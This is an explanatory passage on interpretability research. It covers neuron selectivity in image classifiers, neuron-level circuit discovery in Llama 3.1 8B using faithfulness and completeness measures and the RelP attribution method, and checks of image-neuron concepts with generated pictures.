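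Their experiment shows that image classifiers don't need neurons that respond mainly to one label, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Rana Ali Amjad and coauthors confirmed that removing single selective neurons does little damage, but their results from removing many neurons together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. A network with less selectivity for labels could still have neurons that respond specifically to fur, wheels or beds, because each of these occurs in several classes.

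### Tracing circuits in a language model

Researchers can also keep a few neurons and remove the rest. In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Arora and colleagues used this approach to find circuits, small sets of connected units that carry out a task. They worked mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta.

Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. It came in four versions, and each sentence had a partner in which the number of the subject was different:

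| Sentence | Verb | Partner sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each version, they chose the circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others. Performance, m, was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They kept the circuit's units as they were, set all the others to their averages, and calculated:

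faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit is at its average. They then did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and keeping everything else:

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores the right verb 5 points higher than the wrong one, and 1 point higher when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a difference of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives a difference of 1.2, the circuit's completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05.

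The second measure, completeness, reveals backup neurons. In the version of the cat example where the next layer uses the larger of A and B, a circuit that contains only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But B can produce the same output without A, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible result, which shows that the circuit is missing a neuron.

### What closed the gap with sparse autoencoders

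Earlier studies found that circuits need far fewer sparse autoencoder features than neurons. Arora and colleagues attribute this gap to two choices in those studies.

The size of a neuron circuit depends partly on what is counted as a neuron. An MLP first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into a shorter list of outputs. Earlier comparisons with autoencoder features had counted these outputs as the neurons, but the outputs, like the residual stream, have no activation function to make their axes special. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. This removed most of the gap in circuit size between neurons and autoencoder features, though the features still gave somewhat smaller circuits.

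The other choice was how to find the important units. Nobody can test every possible set, so researchers estimate each unit's contribution and keep the units with the largest. The basic estimate is

contribution = (v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

where v and v′ are the unit's activations on a sentence and its partner, and ∂m/∂v is how fast performance changes with the activation. If a neuron outputs 2 after "The parents" and 0.5 after "The parent", and the rate is 0.4, its contribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. But the rate can change between 0.5 and 2, because the model isn't linear. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the rate over several points in between, which is slow and can be noisy in deep networks.

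Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers when calculating the rates, with the values they have on that sentence. It also corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two signals. If the signals are 3 and 4, the basic method credits each with the full product of 12, while RelP credits each with 6. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

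With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the circuits were about as small as those built from autoencoder features. The model has more than 450,000 neurons, and in this study the same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two units. RelP also slightly improved the circuits made from autoencoders on MLP outputs, but not the circuits made from autoencoders on the residual stream.

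The advantage of activations over outputs held when the researchers chose circuits without partner sentences, and when they set the removed units to zero. It also held in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, where circuits of neurons were competitive with circuits of features. Neurons have a practical advantage as well, since they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. (The comparison in Llama allowed the autoencoder's error to count as one of the circuit's units, so the features did not have to do without the missing information.)

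### Why a small circuit need not be readable

A circuit of 200 neurons can do its task even if many of them have several meanings. Suppose a neuron fires on plural subjects and also on the names of chemicals. None of the test sentences mentions a chemical, so the neuron would work as well in the test as one that fires only on plurals. The removed neurons are also held at their average values, which preserves whatever is the same in all the sentences. The circuit therefore has to account only for the difference between singular and plural, not for how the model knows that a verb comes next.

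Arora and colleagues took their neuron descriptions from Transluce's automatic system. In one agreement circuit, some descriptions are clearly relevant, such as one about plural pronouns like "they". But another neuron has a description about production processes in chemistry for its positive pole, and one that lists French words such as "pourrait" and "va" for its negative pole. Either the neuron has several meanings, or the description misses the one that matters for the task.

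An addition task provides evidence for the second possibility. The researchers gave an instruction-tuned version of the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found at least one neuron for each possible last digit of the answer. One neuron's contribution almost perfectly predicts whether the answer ends in 7. Its description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts on American presidents or history. Another neuron responds when the tens digit of the answer is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s. In both cases, a simple idea about digits could connect the description to the neuron's role in addition, but no one would have guessed that role from the description alone.

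To test whether so many neurons would include some that match any pattern, the researchers also looked for neurons that track the remainder when the answer is divided by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none. The exceptions were a neuron that separates odd from even and one for multiples of 5, and both of these properties depend on the answer's last digit.

In another task, the same version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's answer for five of the six groups, usually in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for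 example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

Changing a single neuron could also have a large effect. One neuron's description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing this neuron's activation alone could make the model name the state instead of its capital. This is strong evidence that the model uses the neuron roughly as its description suggests. But the researchers chose this neuron and the other 22 partly because their descriptions made sense, and the remaining 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit have not been tested this way.

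The researchers also manually excluded 12 neurons from these circuits because those neurons appeared in every task and at many positions in the text. They are always active, so their activity gives little information about any particular input. Like the neurons that adjusted confidence in Jermyn's toy networks, they may be important to the model without representing any concept. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Finding out whether each neuron has one meaning requires testing descriptions on varied text, as in Goodfire's follow-up.

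### Proposing a concept and testing it with new images

Descriptions of image neurons usually come from photographs that activate them, so they can include things that merely happen to be in those photographs. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check a proposed concept by making new images of it. Their method works on the second-to-last layer of a network:

1. Keep only neurons whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median, and take the 20 photographs that activate each one most.
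2. Crop the photographs to the part that excites the neuron, and sort the crops into groups of similar ones.
3. Use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting concepts for each group from a fixed list.
4. Have an image generator draw pictures of each concept.
5. Count how many of these pictures activate the neuron more strongly than 99 per cent of ordinary photographs do.

The activation rate is the share of pictures that pass. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the method produced two candidate descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26 per cent of the beard pictures passed, compared with 98 per cent of the coat pictures, so the method discarded the beard description. A description based only on the original photographs could have included both concepts.

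In a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3 per cent, against 57.9 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods compared. However, the method's verification step discards every concept that scores below the initial average and then recalculates the average. If four concepts score 90, 80, 40 and 30 per cent, their average is 60. Discarding the last two raises it to 85 without improving any description. Without this step, Ji and colleagues obtained 72.9 per cent, which is a fairer measure of how good the proposed concepts are and is still well above CLIP-Dissect's score.

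The rate measures whether a concept is enough to excite the neuron, but not whether other things excite it too. For example, pictures of poodles would probably score well for a neuron that responds to any fur. The generator also adds unrequested details, so a picture of a curly coat is likely to show a whole dog. For a disputed neuron such as unit 55, one could use the generator to make the missing test images, such as cats without a V shape, and count how many excite it.

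Ji and colleagues call this an intervention, but they change the input, not the neuron, so a high rate is evidence of what the neuron responds to and not of how the network uses it. They also removed a neuron in the ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes, and accuracy fell mostly for cats and other felines.
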